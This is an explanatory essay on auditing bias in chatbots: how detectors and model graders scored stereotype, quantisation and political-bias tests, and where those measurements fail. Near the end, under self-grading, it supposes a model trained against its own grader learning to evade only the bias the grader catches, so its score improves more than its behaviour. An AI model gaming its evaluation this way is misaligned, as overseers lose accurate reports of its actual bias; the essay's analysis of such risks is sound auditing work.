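*Towards Auditing Large Language Models* (Wu, Bulathwela and Koshiyama, 2023) is an early audit of chatbots with a trained detector. The team fine-tuned DistilBERT on sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, then used it to compare three OpenAI models. For prompts, they cut sentences from the same datasets just before the word that carried the stereotype, and kept about 200 openings for each of four topics, using only openings that the classifier judged free of stereotypes.

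The models continued each opening, and the classifier gave every sentence a probability of containing a stereotype. A passage's score was the highest probability among its sentences, and a model's score was the average over passages:

| Model | Profession | Gender | Race | Religion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
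| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models became less biased over time. The drop after GPT-2 is large, but GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on race and religion. Scoring each passage by its highest-scoring sentence also penalises long passages. If a classifier had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless sentence, it would flag 27% of harmless three-sentence passages and 65% of harmless ten-sentence ones.

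The scores don't show how often the models produced stereotypes, either. Wu and colleagues tested the classifier on sentences from its source datasets, where its macro-F1 was 0.76, but not on text written by the GPT models. King and colleagues' similar detector flagged sentences such as "Humans eat food". A classifier with that fault could give high scores to harmless passages about any group.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, checked their detector on the outputs they were auditing. Quantisation stores a model's weights with less precision so that it can run on cheaper hardware. They compared ten models with 50 quantised versions on 13 sets of questions. Nine sets have fixed answers and need no detector. For the four with open-ended answers, the detector, Llama Guard 3, classified each response as safe or unsafe.

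They report that many individual responses changed between biased and unbiased after quantisation, even where the overall bias score stayed the same. The largest share of responses to change was 21%, on FMT10K, a set of multi-turn conversations.

Counting how many responses change between biased and unbiased is especially sensitive to a detector's errors. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of unbiased responses, and quantisation rewords every response, but all are unbiased before and after. If the detector's errors before and after are independent, its label will change in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of cases.

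To check Llama Guard, a graduate student labelled 400 responses without access to its verdicts. These formed 200 pairs from before and after quantisation, half of them pairs in which Llama Guard had reported a change:

| Questions | Reported changes that were real | "No change" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a biased claim | 55% | 85% |
| Continuing a stereotyped text | 50% | 85% |
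| Continuing a toxic text | 40% | 90% |
| Replying to a stereotyped text | 90% | 90% |
| Replying to a toxic text | 85% | 90% |
| All | 64% | 88% |

Hua and colleagues treat their rates for the first three kinds of question as upper limits, because only about half of the reported changes for those questions were real. But Llama Guard also missed changes, so the reported rates could be too low. If it reported changes in 10% of pairs, and 64% of those were real, real changes would make up 6.4% of all pairs. If 12% of the other 90% had also changed, that would add 10.8%, giving a true rate of about 17%. This estimate may be too high, because the student's "no change" pairs came from questions on which Llama Guard had reported changes elsewhere.

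The sample included no responses from FMT10K, so the 21% figure was not checked directly. Each row for a single kind of question is also based on only 40 pairs. Another guard model, Qwen 3 Guard, was more accurate when it reported a change (78% were real) but less accurate when it reported no change (72% were right), so switching detectors would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

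### Political bias and model graders

AI companies also audit their own chatbots, with general language models as zero-shot detectors. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political positions ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

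- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias, while emotionally charged ones produced moderate bias, especially those from the liberal side. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity also scored above zero, so a model's score is easier to interpret against the reference score than against 0.

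OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That figure covers all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The grader can't have raised many false alarms if it flagged so few responses, but it could have missed many biased ones, and the post doesn't give its false negative rate.

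Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares pairs of answers. Each of its 1,350 pairs of prompts makes the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as an essay for and against a policy. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers are equally helpful and well argued, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether the model refused. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly, even if neither answer was objectionable by itself. These are the scores for even-handedness:

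| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The models ran with different settings, which weakens the comparison between companies. For example, Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic says that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and said that three outside organisations were working with the company on a broader review covering political conversations.

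### Models that grade themselves

In both companies' tests, the grader judged its own answers as well as other models'. It might favour its own style, or miss bias in its answers because of the same blind spots that produced it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not give itself the top score, which is mildly reassuring, but a grader can inflate its own score without ranking first.

Anthropic reran part of its test with other graders. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness verdicts and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. High agreement shows that the models apply the instructions consistently, but models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

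Disagreements between graders can show that they are, in effect, using different definitions of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer only said the issue was complex instead of doing what the user had asked, whereas Claude marked such pairs down.

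Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, compared models' judgements of their own stereotypes with people's. They had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as their religion, and a situation, such as a job interview. Three language models then extracted the character's other traits, and statistical tests picked out combinations that appeared unusually often. The researchers kept combinations with a "lift" of at least 2:

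lift = share of characters with trait b among those with trait a / share of characters with trait b among all characters

For example, if 5% of all characters worked in finance but 15% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The method produced 1,580 associations. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom and the 23 models rated how much each association reinforces a harmful stereotype, on a scale from 1 to 5.

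The models' average ratings correlated with people's at 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On average, the models rated the associations only 0.11 points less harmful than people did, but the gap varied by subject. Their ratings were 0.13 to 0.31 points lower than people's for stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income, among others, and 0.12 points higher for stereotypes about gender.

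The pattern was similar across companies, so an auditor can't avoid it just by using a grader from a different developer. Education, employment and income were also among the subjects on which the models produced the most harmful associations, so a model that grades itself may be least reliable on the subjects where it is most biased. The human ratings aren't a neutral standard, though, since the panel came from one country and was 90% White. The gaps are also modest on a five-point scale.

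Self-grading is riskier if the developer also trains the model to improve its score. OpenAI says it built its evaluation both to test and to train its models. A model trained this way could learn to avoid only the bias that the grader detects, so its score would improve more than its behaviour. Fresh human labels after training would reveal this, as long as the labellers judged the answers without using the grader.

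### What a text-level detector cannot find

Some of the bias in *StereoTales* appears only across many stories, so an audit that judged them one at a time could have found almost nothing. A detector would be wrong to flag a single story about a non-binary artist, but all 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries disproportionately often, and 12 did the same for Jewish characters with jobs in finance. Each model had between 20 and 45 associations that the human panel rated harmful.

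A detector can also miss unequal decisions, because a rating such as 7 out of 10 contains no biased language to flag. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated job applicants whose CVs and interview transcripts differed only in names and pronouns. Women and members of racial minorities received slightly higher ratings than White men, often by a few percentage points.

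Detecting other unequal treatment requires the same kind of comparison. A chatbot might refuse more requests from one group or give its members shorter answers while remaining polite. Anthropic's paired prompts can detect this for political views, and an auditor could build similar pairs for gender or religion.

Audits without a detector can also miss things, such as the direction of a model's bias. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, gave six models 12,000 Reddit posts in four languages with gaps to fill, and had each model choose ten times between a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical option. The score measures how lopsided the choices were. Ten stereotypical choices score 1, and so do ten counter-stereotypical ones, so a high score doesn't show which way a model leans. Choosing at random would score about 0.25 on average.

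The overall scores for Spanish and German were almost the same, at 0.315 and 0.319, but Spanish scored higher for gender and German scored higher for race and religion. An auditor who uses a text detector can miss similar differences by averaging the rates of flagged text over groups, languages or topics.
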